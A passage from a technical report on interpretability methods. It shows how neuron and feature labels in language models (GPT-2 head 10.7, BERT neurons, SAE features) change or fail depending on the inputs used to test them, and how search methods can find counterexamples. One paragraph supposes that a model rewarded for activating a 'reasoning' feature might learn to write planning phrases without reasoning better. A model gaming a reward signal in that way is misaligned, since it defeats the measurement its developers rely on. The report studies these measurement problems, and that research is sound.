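| 100 each need one, two or three | 50 | 86% |
| All need three parentheses | 150 | 67% |

These figures don't measure the component's precision in ordinary code, where most tokens are not closing parentheses. Its false-alarm rate may be far lower there, but there are also far more negatives. Rai and colleagues caution that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit of their method, which builds on this analysis by amplifying the more reliable components.

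The choice of alternatives matters in the same way for neurons that respond to particular languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the distribution of each neuron's activations across seven languages, using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia per language. A neuron counts as specific to a language, or a group of languages, if its activations there hardly overlap with those elsewhere. To test the selection, the researchers set the chosen neurons to their average activation in the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

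The selection carried over to other text. Disabling the English neurons of Llama 3.1 8B raised the model's loss on English by 1.47 on separate Wikipedia text and by 1.87 on FLORES+, a benchmark of translated sentences. Both tests use edited prose, so they don't show how the neurons respond to slang or misspelt messages.

Disabling the neurons specific to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01, because 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with another language, usually Japanese, which shares many characters with it. Disabling the 232 neurons that Chinese and Japanese had in common raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24 and on Japanese by 0.92. If the researchers had left Japanese out, many of these neurons would probably have seemed specific to Chinese. Likewise, some neurons now classed as Indonesian may respond just as strongly to Malay, which was not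 among the seven languages. Yarkoni raised the same difficulty about pain, where what the brain region seemed selective for depended on the list of rival terms.

Kumaresan and colleagues called a neuron selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell in Tamil-script passages. Their collection had 3,000 passages in Tamil script, 1,000 in Tamil written in Latin letters and 2,000 in English. They found that 44% of their model's active neurons were selective for Tamil script, compared with 14% in each of three Gemma 4 models and 2.5% in a Gemma network with random weights. They note that the measure describes selectivity on the sampled corpus and does not show that a neuron serves only one language.

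The caveat is necessary because the criterion depends heavily on how much of the collection is Tamil. If half of the tokens are in Tamil script, which is roughly the share here, a neuron whose strongest activations fall on random tokens has a 0.6% chance of meeting the criterion. If four fifths were, the chance would be 63%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages because all the models were run on the same passages, although their tokenizers divide the text differently.

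### An attention head with two descriptions

Attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) is the clearest case of a component whose role changed with the inputs.

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that directly affect the answer on IOI prompts. For each prompt, they wrote a counterpart from the same template with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and none was the clear answer. They then ran the original prompt, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on the counterpart. On average, the unmodified model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 reduced this lead substantially, because these heads, which the researchers called Name Mover Heads, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 increased the lead, so these two heads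 normally lower the right name's score relative to the wrong one's.

Wang and colleagues tested what the two heads do with a name by passing the model's early representation of the name through each head's output weights and converting the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 98% of samples, the name was among the five tokens whose scores the head lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. They named the pair Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

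A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In *Copy Suppression*, they describe the head's behaviour in three steps.

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
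3. It lowers the token's score, which makes other completions such as "war" more likely.

They sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had its greatest effect, and 80% fitted all three steps. The suppressed tokens included "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine". Because this sample contains only strong effects, it has the same weakness as a list of top examples, so McDougall and colleagues also measured the head across the whole range. They built a reduced version that could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the scores of those tokens. They then compared the model's output probabilities with the original ones, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

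share explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(head removed)

The result, 76.9%, is a share of the head's total effect, so it gives most weight to the places where the head has the largest effect. It does not measure the precision of the label "copy suppression". In the 1% of completions with the largest effects, the share was 88.1%.

Other evidence came from the weights alone. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. This calculation uses no corpus, but it weights every token equally, so a token that people hardly ever write counts as much as "the".

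### False, or only narrow?

The first description is still correct about what the head contributes to the IOI task, and a causal-role account of function requires only that. The newer description also explains why the head makes this contribution. Head 10.7 lowers the prediction of "Mary" because the Name Movers predict it and "Mary" is already in the sentence.

The first description of what the head responds to was too narrow, and the IOI prompts could not have revealed this. In those prompts, the tokens that the model was about to copy were names, so "suppresses names" and "suppresses whatever the model is about to copy" fitted the results equally well. The 98% figure is a kind of hit rate for names, and a head that suppressed every copied token would score just as high. Oikarinen and colleagues give a similar example of a neuron labelled "black cat" that activates on all cats, where testing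 on more pictures of black cats would not expose the mistake.

The description becomes false when someone uses it for reverse inference on ordinary text. An analyst who saw the head suppressing a token and concluded that the token was a person's name would be wrong about "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine". Wang and colleagues measured only IOI prompts, but the name they gave the head doesn't mention that limit, and readers tend to remember the name. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 recited the circuit and called head 10.7 a "subject suppressor", although the original finding was that the head suppresses the indirect object, which is the right answer.

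The first description also left out what triggers the head, which matters even on the original prompts. If head 10.7 reacts to what earlier layers predict, removing the Name Movers should make it stop suppressing the right name, which would partly make up for their loss. Someone who knew only that the head "suppresses names" would have no reason to expect this. McDougall and colleagues confirmed the effect and found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the compensation.

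Curated probe sets, as well as web text, can reveal the wider role of head 10.7. The head also ranked highest among the model's heads at suppressing the continuation of repeated sequences of random tokens, a curated task without any names. A second probe set that varies what the first one held fixed can therefore show with little effort that a label is too narrow, provided that someone thinks of the right variation.

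*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the IOI circuit on two prompt variants that it should have failed on, according to the published account of how it works. The circuit solved them and did better than the full model, while most of its heads behaved almost exactly as before. So the account was incomplete even for prompts very close to the original ones. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy suppression in small models that sort lists. In these models, the suppressing head works alongside the copying head rather than after it and seems to adjust it only slightly, so the function proposed for GPT-2 may not carry over.

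The role can also differ between models and change during training. Dahiya and Blondin found a head in the fully trained Pythia 160M that, unlike head 10.7, helps the model answer correctly by suppressing the *repeated* name. Early in training, the same head gave that name less than 1% of its attention, and the model preferred the wrong name, with an accuracy of 32%. Accuracy was 34% when both the names and templates were changed, so the preference was not specific to one prompt set.

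### Averages over a chosen set

The evidence that head 10.7 works against the right answer was an average over many prompts. Such an average is a weighted sum:

average effect = share of type 1 × effect on type 1 + share of type 2 × effect on type 2 + …

The researcher chooses how much of a curated probe set each type of prompt makes up, and this choice can determine whether a feature appears to help or harm. Suppose removing a feature lowers the right answer's score by 2 points on one type of prompt and raises it by 1 point on another. With equal numbers of each, the feature appears to help by 0.5 points on average. If only a fifth of the prompts are of the first type, it appears to do harm by 0.4 points on average, though neither average matches its effect on either type of prompt.

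*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important for the IOI task when researchers averaged over the whole dataset. Checking where the feature was active showed that it was involved only in prompts where the repeated name came first, such as "John and Mary … John gave". The same note describes attempts to steer a model's answers by adding a vector to its activations. The average moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of the examples moved the opposite way. The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect together with its mean. Removing awkward examples until the variance is small would not solve the problem, because the researcher would then be choosing the data to suit the hypothesis.

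A component can matter on one example and not on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) identified a separate circuit for each of two minimal pairs that contrast singular and plural nouns, and scored each circuit by the difference in probability between the two verb forms. On one pair, the score fell only from 0.34 to 0.26 when the researchers substituted the other pair's circuit. On the other pair, the same swap lowered the score from 0.07 to −0.22, so the substituted circuit favoured the wrong verb form. A circuit averaged over both pairs would hide this.

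Researchers often "remove" a component by fixing it at its average activation, and the causal effect they measure can also depend on which inputs they average over. Wang and colleagues averaged over the prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI prompts would have preserved whatever is constant in them, including the fact that one name is repeated, so a head that signals repetition would have looked unimportant.

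Many studies report the fraction of the behaviour that a patch restores, which is the change the patch produces divided by the full difference between the two unpatched runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this fraction is meaningful only when the denominator is positive and not too small. When the model barely distinguishes the two inputs, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction can be enormous, so a few such pairs can dominate an average. The paper also recommends testing a proposed circuit on whole families of prompts that were not used to find it, and patching unrelated states as a control. New families are a much harder test than new names in old templates, but they still contain only the variations that someone thought to write.

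## Searching for inputs that activate a feature or contradict its label

A search can find variations that nobody thought to put in a probe set, because it uses the feature's activations to choose what to try next. It can look for the input that activates the feature most strongly, or for one that contradicts the label.

### Optimising images

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, builds an image that activates one unit of a network as strongly as possible. The method began with image-recognition networks, and *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2009.

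1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly.
4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

Without further constraints this tends to produce noisy patterns unlike any photograph, so researchers subtract a penalty:

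score(x) = f(x) − λ × R(x)

Here f(x) is the unit's activation on image x. R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, for instance by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty for unnaturalness. When λ is zero, the search can return any pattern that activates the unit. As λ grows, the image looks more natural but activates the unit less, and more of its appearance comes from the penalty rather than the unit.

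### Optimising text

Step 4 does not work for text, because a token can't change slightly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, swapped whole tokens instead and penalised unusual text. For a text t, they maximised

score(t) = f(t) − λ × average of −log P(token | tokens before it)

The average is the text's cross-entropy under a language model, which is lower for more predictable text. Twelve-token stretches of the Pile average 3.7 under Pythia 12B, an open model, the same as if each token were drawn from about 40 equally likely ones. Thompson and colleagues treat values below 6 as within the normal range. If λ is 1, a swap that raises the cross-entropy by 1 must raise the activation by more than 1 to improve the score.

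Because no single weight suits every feature, they ran eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10.

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. At each position in each prompt, use the gradient to pick the 512 tokens that look most likely to raise the score.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, replacing one token in each.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each weight.
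5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search out of dead ends.

This yields a range of texts from fluent to unreadable. These are some of the results for one neuron in layer 27 of Pythia 12B:

| Text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 4.1 | 3.0 |
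| wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 7.4 | 4.6 |

Thompson and colleagues also studied a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", and compared the search results with the neuron's 64 strongest examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the corpus did. It also found triggers that a corpus would rarely contain, such as "exmaple" and "ie for example". But like a list of top examples, the search can miss what activates the neuron more weakly. Many unrelated prompts activate this neuron up to a level of about 5, and it responds mainly to example phrases only above that level.

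Scanning a corpus can work as well as optimisation. In the same study, the researchers looked for texts whose activations lined up with random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. The best texts from 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better than optimised texts with a cross-entropy below 6.

Later versions of the search do better on SAE features. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested two variants in which other language models periodically rewrite the prompts to make them more fluent. On 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model, the two variants produced text that activated the feature more strongly than the strongest corpus examples in 95% and 97% of cases. GPT-4o, given those examples and the Neuronpedia label, did so in only 17%. In one case the label misled GPT-4o, while the optimised texts revealed that the feature mostly fired on the number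 "1".

However, the comparison allowed any text with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9. Graham and colleagues chose this range to match human writing, but at a cross-entropy of 9 a typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so some of the winning texts may be very strange.

### How visualisations can mislead

An input that strongly activates a unit may be a poor guide to how the unit handles ordinary inputs. Geirhos and colleagues showed this first with networks they had altered. They changed Inception-V1, the image network that Gorton also studied, so that its final units produced arbitrary visualisations, including the Mona Lisa. Its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the accuracy.

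Most networks have not had this treatment, so the researchers also tested the standard Inception-V1. They used the units in its final layer because each stands for a known class, such as cats. At every layer, they correlated the activations from a class's visualisation with those from photographs of the class. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0.

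The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. A score of 0 means that, by this measure, a visualisation of a cat is no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza is. The visualisation does activate the cat unit, but apparently through a different path in the network than photographs of cats do.

That evidence covers one network and one way of making visualisations, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a result for neural networks in general. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know which images produce the lowest and highest values. Predicting 0.5 for every other image limits the error to 0.5. No rule based on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because there is always another unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some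 image. The proof concerns guarantees, so it doesn't establish how informative visualisations usually are.

They advise using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining the visualisations with natural images. Gorton used visualisations alongside training-set images to help isolate what caused a feature to activate. Hu and colleagues cite the work on visualisation to support the broader principle that how researchers measure a component is part of the evidence for their interpretation of it.

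### Language models that write counterexamples

An optimiser needs no label. More recent searches start from the label and have a language model try to prove it wrong.

1. The language model reads the label and some examples of the feature firing.
2. It writes texts on which the feature should fire if the label is right, and near misses on which it should not.
3. A program runs the network on these texts and records the activations.
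4. The language model compares the results with its predictions, then keeps, revises or rejects the label.
5. The cycle repeats until a label survives or the budget runs out.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used such a loop on a feature labelled as detecting English negative contractions. Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" failed to activate it, so the label was revised to the ending of "can't". Nearly all of the feature's firings may have fitted the old label, since "can't" is a negative contraction. The old label's fault was a low hit rate, which nobody could have discovered by reading only texts that activated the feature.

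Han and colleagues scored how reliably texts written from a label activated the feature, across 12 layers in three models. In every layer, their labels scored higher than labels made in the usual single pass. In layer 23 of gpt-oss-20b, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Accuracy in predicting activations on other text improved less, from a range of 0.52–0.70 to 0.65–0.83. Each figure is based on ten features.

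Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tested each label on 12 predicted positives and 12 matched negatives. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and omitted the feature's response to informal French. A refined label ranked first for 64 to 83% of features, depending on the language model used. These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because up to four refined labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time.

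The choice of near misses matters here, as it does in a probe set. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that labels tend to be too broad, and that negative sentences chosen for their similarity expose this more effectively.

### The case of reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough search of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They tested whether features that supposedly detect reasoning respond to reasoning or to the wording that usually comes with it. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text.

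They first inserted a few of the tokens that most activated a feature, typically three, into 64-token passages of web text. In their 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least weakly. In one combination, the average activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning, so the inserted tokens did not fully reproduce the response.

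For each combination, they had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples on up to 20 of the features that passed this test. In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that contained no reasoning but used wording it had identified as a possible trigger, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning example. A paraphrase counted if it activated the feature less than a twentieth as strongly as that example. The search stopped once it had found three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

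The search found inputs that contradicted the labels of all 248 features. One feature activated on a division problem about sharing 17 sweets between two children, and on instructions for a bookshelf that included "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". It did not activate when Gemini rewrote the division problem without the first-person planning.

The bookshelf text is a counterexample only if it contains no reasoning, and someone working out which board goes at the bottom is arguably reasoning. This is the disjunction problem again. Other cases are clearer, such as a description of a corporate safety manual that activated a different feature. The paraphrases are also stronger evidence, because they keep the arithmetic but don't activate the feature. But Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the final verdict on each feature. An independent judge with a written definition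 of reasoning would make the result more convincing. Running the same search on a well-supported label, such as Arabic script, would also help by checking that the procedure doesn't reject every label.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen in this way. The model may represent reasoning across many features at once.

### Existence without frequency

A single recipe that activates a feature refutes the claim that it fires only on medication doses, and a single dose that doesn't activate it refutes the claim that it always fires on them. Neither refutation needs a base rate. But most people who use a label need only the weaker claim that the feature *usually* indicates the concept, and counterexamples found by searching can't refute that, however many there are.

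Suppose two features are both labeled "medication doses" and both have a hit rate of 90%. One also fires on every recipe, and the other on every set of instructions for dyeing wool. For each feature, an agent writes 12 messages with doses and 12 near misses, three of which happen to be the kind that activates the feature. We can compare the agent's results with a million real messages, of which 1,000 mention doses, 10,000 are recipes and one is about dyeing wool.

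| | Feature that also fires on recipes | Feature that also fires on wool dyeing |
|---|---|---|
| Firings on the agent's 12 dose messages | 11 | 11 |
| Firings on the agent's 12 near misses | 3 | 3 |
| Precision on the agent's texts | 79% | 79% |
| True firings in a million messages | 900 | 900 |
| False firings in a million messages | 10,000 | 1 |
| Precision in a million messages | 8% | 99.9% |

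The search gives the two features identical results, yet one is nearly useless in this traffic and the other is almost perfect. The reason is that the two false-alarm figures are sums over the same inputs with different weights:

false-alarm rate in traffic = sum of P(x) over inputs x that set the feature off

success rate of the search = sum of Q(x) over the same inputs

Both sums cover only inputs without the concept. P(x) is the share of such messages that are x, and Q(x) is how often the search tries x when it is looking for a false alarm. A search is useful because Q differs from P, but that difference also means we can't use its success rate as the false-alarm rate. We can't get a base rate from the agent's texts either, because the agent's instructions made half of them positive.

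The search settings also affect the count. Ma and colleagues stopped at three counterexamples of each kind, so a feature that misfires often and one that misfires rarely could end with the same count. The number of rounds is no better as a measure of frequency, because it depends on how easily Gemini 3 Pro could find counterexamples, not on how often people write such texts. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, of which 115 took at most two.

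Chance also strongly affects what a search finds. When Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the "example" neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. With a cut-off of 5, only some runs would have found the neuron's response to example phrases.

A researcher needs a separate sample of inputs to measure how common the search's findings are. Once an agent has discovered that a dose feature fires on recipes, the researcher can sample messages from real traffic and count how many are recipes and how many of those activate the feature. For the reasoning features, the researcher would count how often people write "First, I need to" in messages that involve no reasoning.

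### Do inputs that nobody will meet matter?

There are reasons to doubt that searched inputs are relevant to what a component does. If an input never occurred in training, the feature's response to it cannot help explain why training produced the feature. If it never occurs in deployment, it adds nothing to the false-alarm rate there. The finding that visualisations take a different route through the network adds to this doubt, and Thompson and colleagues accept that their method can mislead when the strongest prompts are unrepresentative.

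The opposing view is that an input's frequency can depend on who benefits from it. Thompson and colleagues note that real inputs often differ from training text, sometimes because users are deliberately adversarial. Training can also change how often an input appears. If a developer rewarded a model for writing text that activates a "reasoning" feature, training would become a search for such text. If Ma and colleagues are right about these features, the model might learn to write more planning phrases without reasoning any better. Once-rare inputs would then become typical, and any precision measured beforehand would be out of date.

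Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment and reveal more about the underlying mechanism. One of the prompts that activated the "example" neuron contains "example f.ie.", which few people will type. Many people write instructions for assembling furniture, though, so the complaint about unnatural inputs carries little weight against the counterexamples to the reasoning features.

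Even a fluent text can be rare. At the Pile's average cross-entropy, a particular twelve-token text has a probability of roughly one in 10¹⁹, so hardly anyone will see any given text, however natural it is. A researcher can instead count the kinds of text that people do see, such as recipes.

When nobody gains from making a feature fire, as in a fixed archive of old documents, a counterexample found by search should be weighted by how often inputs like it occur there. When someone does gain, past frequencies don't limit how often false alarms can occur in the future. The effort a search needs to produce one is then a more useful measure, provided the researcher also reports the search method. A single run for a short text and one neuron of Pythia 12B took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

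## Testing whether a label holds on unfamiliar inputs

Many labels fail on ordinary text from a source that nobody consulted when writing them, even without searching for counterexamples. The best-known demonstration is an experiment on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once.

### One neuron, three descriptions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through the model: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. There were 624,712 sentences in total. BERT places a special marker at the start of each sentence, and the marker's 768 activations in the final layer serve as a summary of the sentence. The researchers treated each of the 768 as a neuron and read the ten sentences from each collection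 that activated it most.

The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three text collections, though the model was the same. On Quora, they asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who had only one of these collections would have had a convincing label and no sign that it didn't fit the other two.

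To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a random neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and the rest were ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it was a top ten or a random ten. Two annotators judged each set.

| | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
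|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 of 10 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 of 10 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 of 10 |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The counts for the separate collections add up to 25, 33 and 29, so each item counted is apparently one set of ten sentences from one collection. If so, the average of 2.5 comes from fewer than 25 neurons and is rather uncertain. The difference between 80% and 14% is much too large to be due to chance, even with such small samples.

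### Why the patterns changed

This is partly because the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using only its activations. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one collection may therefore be far from the sentences furthest along it in another.

It is better to read the top examples from each collection separately than to pool them. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations in each pair of collections, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one collection, hiding any pattern in the other.

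Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The researchers attribute the patterns to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. To test this, they compared how close the top ten sentences were to each other with how close each was to its nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions overlapped by an average of 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically significant over all the data, but both overlaps are small. This evidence supports closeness as one source of the patterns, but I would hesitate to call it the main one.

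In the Quora dataset, the 1% of questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons. These outliers may be why neuron 221 seemed to detect song meanings, although the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of questions.

People find patterns that are not there. The six annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set on average, and they disagreed about more than a third of the random sets.

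### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which activations can represent a concept.

- A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point.
- A *dataset-level* concept also has such a direction, but only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences containing it form a cluster, and a direction may happen to end there.

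Only a label for a global concept should still hold when the corpus changes. To see how common such concepts are, the researchers used single tokens as stand-ins. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences in a corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted how often a token such as "quick" occurred in each group. They then checked whether the count rose or fell steadily across the groups. They did this for 768 neurons and 915 tokens, or about 700,000 pairs.

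| Collection | Pairs with a steady rise or fall |
|---|---|
| Novels | 27.0% |
| Question-answering passages | 22.7% |
| Wikipedia | 29.6% |
| Quora | 27.8% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily in a single collection one time in 60, or 1.7%. They would do so in all four collections, if the collections were independent, less than one time in ten million. The second rate is the right comparison for the 1.9%, so the closeness of 1.9% to 1.7% is not evidence that global concepts don't exist.

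A fairer comparison assumes that the trends within each collection are real but unrelated to those in the others. Multiplying the four rates then gives 0.5%, about a quarter of the observed 1.9%. Some of the excess may come from common tokens, whose counts are less noisy in every collection. However, most of the pairs in the 1.9% had trends in the same direction in all four collections, which would happen only one time in eight if the directions were random.

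BERT has global directions, but they are rare. When Quora showed a steady trend, the other three collections also had one about 7% of the time. The tokens with the most trends across all four were the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that many of these directions follow grammar or style rather than subject matter.

### How far SAE features escape

BERT's sentence summaries are a hard case for labelling because one list of activations has to represent everything in a sentence, whereas an SAE feature usually fires on particular tokens. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the final layer in detail, though an informal check of two earlier layers suggested the same illusion. They also read only the top ten sentences, and sampling across activation levels might have exposed some of the bad labels within a single collection.

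A more serious objection is that random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Perhaps the neurons of this layer are the wrong units, in which case we should expect their labels to change. But if a random direction gives a convincing pattern four times in five, finding one is very weak evidence that any kind of unit represents anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights as a control and comparing the result with the one from the trained network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparently meaningful activity in a dead salmon. SAEs need this control too, as Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled their transformer's weights.

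SAE features have one clear advantage over BERT's neurons. An SAE feature is zero on most inputs, so it can stay off throughout a corpus that lacks its concept, whereas a neuron always has a top-ranked sentence. But the SAE learns its features from one body of text, and they may be dataset-level, meaning that they represent a consistent concept only within that text.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this for one concept, whether a question is answerable. They searched SAEs with 131,000 features for the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages. The best features in the later of two layers were about 80% accurate on SQuAD. Several also did well on equations with missing variables, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, but they did badly on a set of yes/no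 questions.

In the earlier layer, the SAE had good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had found different ones. A researcher who labelled the SQuAD features "answerable question" would have given a general name to something closer to a concept specific to that dataset. Linear classifiers trained on the raw activations also transferred unevenly, so the problem is not limited to SAEs.

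Most labelling studies still take their examples from a single corpus. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list five studies that described parts of Llama 3.1 8B. No two used the same text, and four used only one corpus. If two of these studies describe the same component differently, the difference in text may be the reason.

A label can fail on new inputs because the feature fires without the concept, because it does not fire when the concept is present, or because the SAE no longer reconstructs the model's activations. These failures need different tests and remedies.

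### Firing without the concept

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose labels had scored best on an automated test. For each neuron, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fitted them. They also had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired.

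The label fitted 50% of the firings (the precision, as this report uses the term), and the neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that fitted the label (the hit rate). The paper calls the first figure recall and the second precision, as Paulo and colleagues do. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

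The automated test had missed these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will include it, so the mistaken label will almost always get a perfect score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues gave both years equal weight, which exposes the mistake. But their hit rate is measured on a list of words. In text where "2000" is nine times as common as "2001", the neuron's hit rate would be 90% instead of 50%.

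In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) labelled each sparse autoencoder feature of an image classifier using the 25 training images that activated it most. The labels tended to match the content of unfamiliar or distorted images less well than that of familiar ones.

To test for false firings, a researcher can measure precision on the new source as on pretraining text, but should mix in some texts on which the feature did not fire. Like the random sentences in the BERT study, these texts show how readily the judge finds the concept in any text.

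Lower precision does not by itself count against the label, because the concept may simply be rarer in the new source. The false-alarm rate is the better guide, and it follows from figures the researcher already has:

false-alarm rate = firing rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − base rate)

If a feature fires on 2% of messages and half of those firings are wrong, its false-alarm rate is about 1% whether the base rate is 1% or 5%, so a rough estimate of the base rate is enough. If the false-alarm rate is much higher than on the original text, the next step is to read the false firings and see whether they have something in common.

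### Silence when the concept is present

A sample of texts that activated a feature cannot reveal the texts it missed, so a test for misses has to start from texts that contain the concept. One way to get them is to write new texts similar to those that activated the feature. Tian and colleagues did this and found that some clearly interpretable features failed to activate on most of the new texts. To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the researchers had people compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples that had activated it, without telling them which kind of text they were judging. The annotators rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature, so the misses were mostly due to gaps in the features rather than poor imitations.

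This method doesn't use a label, so it can distinguish a feature with gaps from a label that is too broad. However, it left out features that fired too rarely or needed more context than a short excerpt provides. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features remained in the main analysis, and the others may well have behaved differently.

Feature absorption is a known cause of some gaps. An SAE may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training rewards it for using few features at a time, so it may learn to leave the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. The mathematics feature then looks correct on everything that activates it but misses most of algebra. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) discusses this loss of recall and argues for training SAEs on a single domain. Single-domain training may give better features, but their labels would need retesting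 outside the domain.

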